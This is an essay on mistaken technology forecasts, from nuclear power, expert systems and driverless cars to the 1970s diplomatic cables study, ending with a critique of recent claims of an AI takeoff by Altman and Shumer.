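The AEC chairman's prediction is one of the best-known mistaken forecasts. Two others came from computing and concerned the expert systems of the 1980s and the driverless cars that companies promised for about 2020. Unlike Langley's flying machine, all three technologies worked, at least in prototype, when people made the boldest claims for them. The forecasters misjudged how much the technologies would cost, how far they would improve or how soon they would be ready.

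### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers in September 1954 that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected people to live far longer and to know of great famines only as history.

Supporters of nuclear power have long argued that Strauss meant fusion, not fission, when he spoke of electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, suggested that he had named no power source because the AEC's fusion programme was secret at the time. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined the argument in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no evidence for it in Strauss's papers. The staff's suggestions for the speech were about reactors. Several days after the speech, radio interviewers asked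 Strauss about the phrase and about power from "atomic piles" (reactors), and he answered that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

Strauss told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the power industry rejected the phrase "too cheap to meter". The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for a fifth of the bill, for example, free fuel lowers it by only a fifth, because the customer still has to pay for the power station and the wires. William Laurence, the science reporter of the New York Times, was more impressed and expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within ten years that only hydroelectric power could compete.

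So Strauss's phrase is poor evidence of what experts believed in 1954. The official forecasts of the next two decades are better evidence, and they were badly wrong too.

### Forecasts of a nuclear century

Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* collects twelve years of forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980.

| Year of forecast | Capacity expected in 1980 (gigawatts) |
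|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1966 | 95 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1970 | 150 |
| 1972 | 132 |
| 1974 | 102 |

The United States had about 52 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1980, closer to a forecast made in 1962 than to one made in 1974. The forecasts had risen with sales. Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. Manufacturers had sold some of the early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs, so the first buyers did not see the full cost of a reactor. Resources' *Atomic power plants* noted at the time that the high end of each Atomic Energy Commission forecast tended to become the low end of the next.

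Forecasts of nuclear capacity in 2000 were further off. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts by then. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, it had 98. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave 3,600 gigawatts as its most likely figure for the world in 2000. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) puts the world total at 400 gigawatts even at the end of 2025.

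The IAEA had a respectable argument for its figure. The price of oil had quadrupled within three months. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear fuel to cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil. A kilowatt of capacity running 65% of the time produces about 5,700 kilowatt-hours a year, so a nuclear station would save about $70 a year on each kilowatt. They thought this would repay its extra building cost within three or four years. They knew of other obstacles, including finance, safety and public opposition, but still gave 3,600 gigawatts as their reference case and said this figure would hardly change if fossil fuel prices fell by a third.

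Nuclear fuel did stay cheap. But growth in electricity demand slowed, partly because the same rise in oil prices encouraged people to save energy. By Gielecki and Hewlett's figures, American demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. Over twenty years, demand would grow 4.9-fold at the first rate and 1.8-fold at the second. French planners also overestimated demand. According to Global Chance, they forecast in 1973 that it would reach 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it was about 430.

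Reactor construction costs undermined the forecasts even more. The next table comes from a federal study of 75 American plants, *Analysis of nuclear power plant construction costs*, as Gielecki and Hewlett reproduce it. Costs are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and exclude interest.

| Construction began | First estimate | Estimate when 90% complete | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 583 | 623 |
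| 1968–69 | 361 | 877 | 1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,105 | 1,407 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,773 | 1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,160 | 2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 1,937 | 2,132 |

Every group of nuclear plants cost more than twice its first estimate. The utilities learned from experience, raising their first estimates by more than 160% in a decade, but actual costs rose faster. For plants begun in 1972 and 1973 they expected to pay $594 per kilowatt, close to what plants begun six years earlier had cost, so they seem to have been estimating the price of the previous generation of reactors.

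Gielecki and Hewlett give several reasons for the rising costs. Utilities moved to large designs before anyone had much experience with small ones, and most reactors were custom-built. Engineers had to change designs during construction, partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plants took so long to build that the lessons from one came too late for the next.

Some people saw the problem at the time. In 1978 Irvin C. Bupp of Harvard Business School complained of "systematic confusion of expectation with fact, of hope with reality" (quoted in Multinational Monitor, 1986). He said that nobody had independently analysed what finished plants had cost. Such an analysis would have been the nuclear equivalent of Crocker's reports from factories that had already installed electric motors, but it would have reached the opposite conclusion.

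Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at around 17% in the mid-1990s and had fallen to 9% by 2025, although reactors produced more electricity that year than ever before. France is the main exception. Its planners overestimated demand by 75%, but they built the reactors, and the country has got most of its electricity from them since the 1980s. Fission did change how France produces its power, but the predictions about its price and its spread to the rest of the world were wrong.

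### Expert systems

An expert system is a computer program that applies rules taken from a human specialist. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules covered bacteria that are rod-shaped, give a negative result in the Gram staining test and grow without oxygen. If all three conditions held, the rule gave evidence of strength 0.6 that the organism was a *Bacteroides*. To test a possible diagnosis, the program looked for rules that led to it. It then checked each of their conditions by applying further rules or by asking the doctor. When two rules with strengths a and b supported the same conclusion, it combined them:

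combined strength = a + b(1 − a)

Two rules with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave a combined strength of 0.8. The method worked well when the problem suited it. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists judged MYCIN's meningitis treatments acceptable 65% of the time, slightly more often than those of any Stanford faculty doctor in the comparison.

Businesses soon wanted such programs. From 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the parts for each computer a customer ordered, and by the middle of the decade the company estimated that it was saving about $40 million a year. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, by which time the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

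In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge, translate between languages and talk with their users. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about the project in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They predicted that the wealth of nations, which had depended on land, labour and capital, would come to depend on "information, knowledge, and intelligence". The American and British governments responded with large programmes of their own.

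XCON saved money, but it was hard to maintain. It began with fewer than 1,000 rules. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and its maintainers were changing roughly half of them every year as the company brought out new products. Anyone who changed a rule had to know which other rules it affected. Most pairs of rules did not interact, but the number of possible pairs had grown from under half a million to about 19 million. A company that bought an expert system therefore also had to keep updating it for as long as it was in use.

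The programs also contained no knowledge beyond their rules. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described how MYCIN would treat a patient with cholera. It would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline, which would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before then. Human experts know such things without needing them written down, but programmers could not turn them all into rules.

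By the late 1980s companies had computerised the narrow, stable tasks that rules handled well, and adding more rules was bringing smaller gains. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less money. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, having cost about $400 million. It had built fast parallel machines, but hardly anyone outside the project wanted them, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

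Software built on rules is still common in banking, insurance and tax, although few people now call it an expert system. The project's larger aims also came closer, through programs that learn from examples. People who predicted in 1983 that computers would one day translate and hold conversations were early, but they were wrong if they expected computers to do it with rules from experts.

### Driverless cars by 2020

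In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected fully autonomous cars "in approximately two years". In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in a ride service in 2021. A month later Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that driverless cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides within five years". General Motors planned a large city service for 2019. In March 2018 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, ordered up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, to be built in the first two years of production. It said they could then provide a million trips a day.

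These companies stood to gain from optimism, since it attracted investors and engineers, but they also had evidence for it. Computers had become much better at recognising objects in pictures since 2012. Google's project reported to California's motor vehicle department that in 2015 its test cars drove an average of about 1,200 miles before a human had to take over because of a fault or for safety. In 2016 the average was about 5,100 miles. A few more years of fourfold improvement would have made the cars reliable enough for almost any use, but in 2017 the average rose only to about 5,600 miles.

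Such figures are a crude measure, because companies decided which incidents to count and where to test. But a slowdown like this would be expected if the remaining failures come from rare situations. Suppose a car fails in ten common situations, each of which comes up once in 1,000 miles, and in 10,000 rare ones, each of which comes up once in ten million miles. It fails about once every 91 miles. Fixing the ten common faults raises this to once every 1,000 miles. To improve it by the same factor again, engineers have to fix more than 9,000 rare faults, and a fleet has to drive ten million miles, on average, to meet any given one. The example exaggerates the difficulty, because real driving software can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, but it shows why quick early progress was a poor guide to later progress.

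It was also hard to prove that a driverless car was safe. There are about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to go about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower. That distance is about 3 divided by the existing death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover it.

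Most of the companies gave up. Uber sold its driverless division in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Waymo carried on, and in 2020 it opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, with about 3,000 cars (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). By September, after another expansion, the service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) or, by another count, 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October the company began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of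 robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But weekly rides were only about 8% above their April peak, and from July to September the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months that year. Its remote staff helped the cars about four times per 100 rides. The collision rate, which includes even the slightest collisions, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters.

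### False or early?

The forecasts that named a year did not come true by that year. Ford's high-volume service never opened, and human drivers still provided almost all of Lyft's rides in 2021. Waymo has also not yet reached the million trips a day it promised. Waymo doesn't publish a total, but even four million trips a month, the figure in Herger's title, would be only about an eighth of that rate.

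Passengers in 14 American cities can now order a driverless car, which people who called the idea hopeless did not expect. Forecasters predicted driverless cars too early, but it is not yet clear whether they were early or wrong about the transformation, because so little has changed for most travellers. By Liberal.gr's figures, Waymo gave as many rides in a week in March 2026 as Uber gives worldwide in half an hour. If Waymo doubled in size every year, it would take more than eight years to catch up with Uber. If its growth in other cities slows as it has in California, it may never catch up.

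The cause of a delay affects how likely the transformation is to come later. Rare situations become less of an obstacle to self-driving cars as a fleet drives more miles, as long as the funding continues. More effort did not help expert systems in the same way, because each new rule made the next one harder to add, and the goal had to wait for a different method. Reactor costs in the United States rose as the industry gained experience, so building more reactors in the same way did not solve the problem.

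Contemporaries could have looked for these differences. The cost of finished reactors was on record by the early 1970s, XCON's maintainers knew how many rules they changed each year, and anyone could look up how far test cars in California drove between failures. These figures could not have predicted when a transformation would happen, but they were better evidence than orders or investment, which mainly reflect what buyers and investors expect.

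### How well old forecasts have done

Finding out how often technology forecasts fail requires scoring a whole list of them, including the ones nobody remembers, rather than citing three famous failures.

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It names a hundred technical innovations "very likely" to appear in the last third of the century, from pocket telephones to artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the book's record, quotes Kahn's biographer calling the book "the fundamental text" of futurology.

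Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight technologists and futurists to judge Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts of "very likely" innovations. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80%, about 80 of the innovations should have arrived, so Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in each of the other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the steady fall in the cost of computing, which gave forecasters a reliable trend.

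Albright's figure measures precision, the share of announced changes that happened, but not recall, because the panel did not score innovations that Kahn and Wiener had left out. The economist John Kay (1998) gives some idea of what a test of recall would find. In *The future is not what it used to be*, he argued that someone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much in transport, materials and medicines, and too little only in electronics. He also pointed out that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people did not want them, so even a correct forecast of what engineers can do may be wrong about what people will use.

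Other forecasters have reported higher accuracy. The futurist Andy Hines wrote on his blog Hinesight that his own group's forecasts were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his, with 3% wrong. Hines wondered why Albright's figure was so much lower. One likely reason is that forecasters judge their own predictions more leniently than a panel of outsiders would.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large charitable foundation, wanted to check the predictions of people who had not become famous by being right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Karnofsky (2022) concluded in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*,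 on his blog Cold Takes, that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

The programmer Dan Luu went through many futurists' predictions in detail and found their record quite bad, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He thinks this should also lower confidence in present-day attempts to plan for the distant future.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people score vague predictions. If a writer makes 100 predictions and 30 are clearly right, 40 clearly wrong and 30 too vague to settle, the writer's score is 60% if the vague ones count as right, 30% if they count as wrong and 43% if the scorer leaves them out. Reviewers also disagree about what a writer meant. One of Arb's scorers marked a forecast by Heinlein as wrong, assuming he meant mass space travel, but some readers thought he had meant something more modest. Leech, who worked on the scoring,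 often smirked at claims from the 1950s and then realised that they had come true under different names.

Easy predictions can also raise a score. Predicting that computers will get faster deserves less credit than predicting that people will carry telephones in their pockets, but each counts as one correct prediction unless the scorer adjusts for difficulty. The scorer has to judge that difficulty after learning the outcome, and, as Fischhoff's students showed, an outcome tends to seem likely once it is known.

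Most of the predictions Arb found had no clear date, so it generally assigned them the average time horizon of the writer's other predictions. That is a reasonable guess for a large sample, but it can determine whether any single forecast is scored as right or wrong. An undated prediction in 2016 that driverless taxis were coming would be wrong with a five-year horizon but right, at least in some cities, with a ten-year one.

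## Two million diplomatic cables: how well contemporaries judge importance

The panel that scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had no list of the innovations the two men had left out. Risi, Sharma and colleagues had something closer to a complete list of events in American diplomacy for their 2019 study, *Predicting history*. They used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies and consulates sent between 1973 and 1979. Most deal with routine matters such as officials' travel schedules and embassy parties.

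Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of these cables, or 0.09%, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American foreign policy. The study tested whether these were the cables that diplomats had treated as important in the 1970s.

### Two scores for every cable

Nobody had asked the diplomats to rate their cables' importance, so the researchers inferred it from each cable's labels. "Cherokee", for example, meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable. Other labels showed how secret or urgent it was, or marked it as administrative. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables, picked 22 of these labels and gave each a positive or negative weight. A cable's score is the sum of its labels' weights, and the cable counts as flagged if its score is above a chosen cut-off.

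A machine-learning model, standing in for Danto's ideal chronicler, produced a second score. The model used the cables' text and thousands of labels. Another program sorted the text's vocabulary into 500 topics, which are groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "Iraq", "Baghdad" and "Saddam". The model consisted of decision trees, which sort cables by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The model learned what kinds of cable historians had chosen from 1973 to 1978, then estimated how likely historians were to choose each cable from 1979.

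The model is only a rough substitute for the ideal chronicler. It had no information beyond the cables, and only a crude summary of what they said. But it was trained on choices that historians made long after 1979, which nobody could have known at the time.

### Precision, recall and the F1 score

For the cables, precision and recall are:

precision = correctly flagged cables / all flagged cables

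recall = correctly flagged cables / all cables that historians chose

Since it is easy to do well on one of them alone, the study combined them in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. With a precision of 2% and a recall of 100%, F1 is only 0.04, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.51.

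The researchers tested the contemporaries' score on four samples. Each included all 1,723 chosen cables, but the number of unchosen ones varied. The last column of the table follows from the definition of F1.

| Unchosen cables for each chosen one | F1 of the contemporaries' score | F1 from flagging every cable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (the true ratio) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

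The diplomats' labels were equally informative in all four samples. F1 fell because there were more unimportant cables to flag by mistake. Suppose a rule flags 86 of every 100 chosen cables and 14 of every 100 unchosen ones. If the two kinds are equally common, 86% of its flags are correct. In reality there are 113,200 unchosen cables for every 100 chosen ones, so the rule makes 15,848 false flags for every 86 correct ones, and only about 0.5% of its flags are correct. A stricter cut-off would remove most of the false flags, but it would also miss most of the important cables.

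### The results for 1979

The most complete results are for the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians chose 168. For each score, the researchers used the cut-off that produced the highest F1.

| | Contemporaries' score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 17 | 27 |
| False flags | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
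| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

When both were scored on the same cables, the model's F1 was about four times as high as the contemporaries'. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) compares an F1 of 0.14 for the model with 0.05 for the contemporaries, but the model's figure covers only 1979, while the contemporaries' figure covers all seven years.

Contemporaries did far better than chance. A random selection of 770 cables from 1979 would have included, on average, 0.4 of those the historians chose. The 770 cables identified by the diplomats' labels included 17, about 42 times as many. Those 17 were 2.2% of the 770, which is still 25 times the 0.09% of cables that the historians chose over all seven years. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables in the whole collection concerned major events, including the Iranian Revolution and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty.

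Yet about 98% of the flagged cables were left out of the official record, and 90% of the cables in it had not been flagged. People who wrote about the study mostly stressed these failures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in Bloomberg News' *We're living in historic times. Or are we?* (2019), asked whether Danto was right that nobody can recognise a historic event at the time, and answered, "Not quite, but pretty close." He wrote that the highest-scoring cables were only slightly more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones. The difference was four percentage points, but that is more than 40 times the average cable's 0.09% chance of being chosen.

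Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that there was "a kind of narcissism of the present". The 753 false flags are weak evidence of this. A diplomat who marked a cable secret or urgent was not claiming that historians would care about it. The researchers, not the diplomats, decided how high a score counted as a flag, and they did so knowing which cables historians had chosen, which nobody could have known in 1979.

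### Why rare events are hard to pick out

For 1979, the contemporaries' score flagged 10.1% of the chosen cables and 0.23% of the others, so a flag multiplied the odds that a cable was important by about 43 (the likelihood ratio). A flag was strong evidence, but the odds before considering it were about 1 to 1,900. The next table shows what the same flag would mean if important cables were more common.

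| Share of candidates that are important | Chance that a flagged one is important |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,915 (the cables of 1979) | 2% |

So low precision does not by itself show poor judgement. Choosing from a shortlist of ten serious candidates is much easier than searching a year of diplomatic traffic. But some of the diplomats' apparent skill may have come from easy distinctions, such as telling treaty negotiations from travel schedules. On a shortlist, the unimportant candidates would look more like the important ones, so a flag would probably be weaker evidence of importance.

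### What the labels and the model each found

The model missed most of the chosen cables that the contemporaries' score found. Of the 168 chosen cables, the score found 17 and the model found 27, but only 3 were the same, so together they found 41. Part of the difference may come from where each cut-off happened to fall.

The researchers read the 25 cables with the highest contemporaries' scores among those the historians had not chosen. Almost all were secret, and many carried the "Cherokee" label or the highest urgency. The top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Such labels partly reflect who was involved. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), an earlier analysis of State Department cables, found that the most senior officials tended to seek special protection for their own messages.

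The model gave more weight to subject matter. It ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although its sender had not marked it urgent or restricted and it had gone to many readers.

The model did badly on subjects that became important later. One cable in the official record is part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The sender had filed it as unclassified administrative business, and it was the only cable of its kind among those the historians chose. The model gave it the second-lowest score of any chosen cable. It now looks important because of later events in the history of gay rights, so nothing in the files of the 1970s could have established its importance.

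The model might be more useful for filtering cables than for judging their importance. Scientific American reports that, when the researchers tuned it to filter, it discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those in the official record. For 1979, that would leave a historian about 12,900 cables to read, about 134 of them in the record.

### Whether the official record measures importance

Emily Erikson, a sociologist at Yale who was not involved in the study, pointed out to Scientific American that a few historians chose which cables to include. If other historians would have chosen very differently, nobody could have predicted the choices well, however clearly they saw the future. Risi and colleagues do not know how much historians agree, and suggest testing it.

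A larger problem is that much of the official record for these years had not yet been published. The State Department's Office of the Historian, which compiles the record, lists its volumes in *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series*. In December 2020, more than a year after the study appeared, the volumes covering the Iranian Revolution, Poland, Western Europe, and Japan and Korea were still awaiting declassification. The first volume on the Iranian hostage crisis, which began in November 1979, had come out only a month earlier. Cables on these subjects could count as chosen only if a different volume included them.

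Cables that diplomats flagged about the Iranian Revolution therefore often counted as false flags, even though few people would now call the revolution unimportant. The missing volumes may also help to explain why historians had chosen 0.05% of the cables from 1979 but almost 0.10% of those from the six years before. They make the contemporaries look worse at judging importance than they were, though nobody has shown by how much. Risi and colleagues published their data and code, so someone could check how many of the 753 false flags have since entered the record.

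Secrecy can also keep important documents out of published volumes. A volume on Iran from 1951 to 1954, published in 1989, contained nothing about the CIA's covert action there. The Office of the Historian acknowledges this in the volume it later compiled to fill the gap.

### One event, thousands of cables

The study treats each cable as an event. Diplomats tried to keep each message to one subject, but they sent many messages about anything that mattered. IranWire reports that a WikiLeaks collection of American documents from 1979 contains more than 5,000 about Iran. Historians chose only 168 cables from that year, across all subjects. Even if all 168 had been about Iran, a diplomat who flagged all 5,000 would have been wrong more than 96% of the time by the study's measure, despite being right that the revolution mattered.

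To find out how much this mattered for the model, the researchers read its 173 false flags and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct ones. Counting those 83 as correct raises the model's precision from 13.5% to 55% and, by their calculation, its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24. A separate check, which gave credit for flagged cables whose text resembled that of a chosen one, made almost no difference. The researchers report no similar count for the contemporaries' 753 false flags. Since eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events, many of the 753 may have too. The study therefore shows that most flagged cables are forgotten, which is a much weaker claim than that most flagged events are forgotten.

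*Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) instead looked for periods when diplomats suddenly sent many more cables on a subject, and examined the thirty largest bursts. Many matched well-known events, but the second largest reflected only a change in how diplomats used a label for transport. Smaller bursts were less likely to match an event historians recognise. Some of these may reflect events historians have overlooked, such as a 1975 United Nations debate over who should command foreign troops in South Korea.

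### Beyond diplomacy

Diplomats worked in one organisation, read reports from all over the world and had to label each message as they sent it. People who lived through the Industrial Revolution had nothing comparable. The shift to coal was so gradual that no single document could have announced it. A study of cables can test how well people pick out important events and decisions, but it is weak evidence of whether they notice slow changes in how a society produces things.

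Recognising importance is also easier than predicting what will happen. By 1979 anyone in the State Department could see that Iran mattered, but in August 1978 the CIA had judged that the country was not in a revolutionary situation.

No replication of the cables study seems to have been published. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) cite it only in a footnote in *Predicting the Past*, but they propose a kind of experiment that could build on it. Organisers would collect newly released documents, describe their background to historians, and ask them to predict what the documents show and state how confident they are. The same method could test whether historians working separately choose the same cables as important.

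Political forecasts avoid one weakness of the cables study because forecasters can state probabilities at the time, so researchers don't have to infer them from labels. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about rare changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject.

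## Arguments from these cases about AI

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often make claims about how the present will look in hindsight, and they cite the Wright brothers, the physicists of 1939 or the electric motor as support. Some writers conclude from these cases that a transformation is close or already under way, and others that it will take decades.

### "The takeoff has started"

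In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get back out. The singularity is a hypothetical time when machines surpass people and improve too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the term in 2005, when he predicted human-level AI for around 2029 (Fortune, 2026).

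Altman argues that a takeoff can be under way while life seems ordinary. His first premise is that researchers already use AI to do AI research, so each advance helps to produce the next. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". His second is that people quickly get used to marvels, and that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

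If people get used to marvels, an ordinary-looking 2025 was not strong evidence against a takeoff. It wasn't evidence for one either, because life would also have seemed ordinary if no takeoff had begun. Altman's description of progress as "one smooth curve" also fits badly with his claim that humanity has passed an event horizon. A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval has the same shape from every point on its curve, so there is no special point to pass. Someone watching computers improve in 1985 would also have seen a flat past and a vertical future.

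His case for a takeoff therefore depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make further improvements. Suppose each improvement leads to another half its size. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which comes to 2, so AI would double researchers' progress without causing a takeoff. A takeoff requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large, just as a chain reaction requires each fission to cause at least one other. Altman reports that some scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive, but that doesn't show whether AI research has reached that point.

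A reply from the University of Sydney objects that people still start every round of training or engineering, and that a model never edits its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) while it runs. Altman had already conceded that AI was not rewriting itself autonomously. The objection also doesn't settle how strong the feedback is, since Fermi's team had to build its pile by hand and the pile still sustained a chain reaction. Kahn (2025) sided with Altman in *Past the event horizon*, citing new research.

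In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to the word "gentle". He thanked Altman for the essay but said it tried to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Another reply, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, advised reading the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as to inform. The head of an AI company has reason to announce a takeoff whether or not one has begun, so his announcement is weak evidence that one has.

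Altman thought systems that could "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He gave no date for "intelligence too cheap to meter", a variation on Strauss's phrase about electricity, but he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses once machines can build data centres. If machines do take over that work, this would partly answer the power industry's objection to Strauss, that customers would still have to pay for the power station.

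### The comparison with February 2020

Matt Shumer runs a company that makes AI writing tools. *Something Big Is Happening* (Losey, 2026) reports that he published an essay of the same name on his blog on 9 February 2026 and that it drew more than 80 million views within days. The shortened version in Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), asks readers to "think back to February 2020", when a few people were talking about a virus overseas. He thinks we are in the "this seems overblown" phase of "something much, much bigger than Covid". A repost of the longer original, *Something Big*, makes the same comparison in more detail, including the booming stock market and the full restaurants.

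His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In February 2020 most people dismissed warnings of a change that then overturned their lives in about three weeks.
2. AI now does the technical part of his own job, and it will do the same to law, finance, medicine and other work on screens within one to five years.
3. Most people haven't noticed, because they judge AI by old or free versions.

He concludes that people should prepare now, while others still think the warnings exaggerated.

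The first premise shows only that a dismissed warning can be right. People who say "this seems overblown" are sometimes right too. Many feared that the 2009 swine flu would be far deadlier than it was, but writers rarely open an essay with that example.

The second premise matters most. In February 2020, someone in New York could look at Wuhan to learn what was coming, because the virus infected people in much the same way everywhere. Shumer's argument works only if what happens to programmers is as good a guide to what will happen to lawyers. But a programmer can run code and see within minutes whether it works, while a flaw in a contract may stay hidden for years. Coogan points out in *AI Is Not Covid* that a surgeon's patients still want him to operate. A commenter on Coogan's piece called AI "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands and face to face have the least to worry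 about.

Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, adds that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and liability. Shumer partly agrees, writing that the effects will "take some time to ripple through the economy" and that licensing and regulation will slow them in some fields. Even by his own account, then, the comparison with COVID fails on speed, since one to five years is much longer than three weeks.

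In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, the psychologist Gary Marcus disputes Shumer's evidence. Shumer wrote that he leaves the AI alone for four hours and returns to finished work that is "usually perfect", but Marcus objects that he offers no data on errors. Shumer also cites the research organisation METR on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete. Marcus notes that he left out that METR counts a task as within an AI's ability if it succeeds half the time. Marcus also cites a different METR study, in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That study is a good reason to distrust impressions like Shumer's. Marcus agrees, though, that something had recently changed and that users could leave the newest systems to work alone more than before.

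Shumer's third premise is partly a fair point about out-of-date experience. But he also says that anyone who still doubts AI's progress hasn't used the current models, has an incentive to play it down, or is relying on experience from 2024. This assumes that no critic is both informed and honest, so no criticism could count against him. The CIA's analysts protected their confidence in the Shah in a similar way.

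His advice that readers spend an hour a day trying the best available model on their own work is better than his argument. Doing so is like taking the electric railway to the Wrights' pasture. Readers who also time the work and check it for mistakes will avoid the error that METR found.

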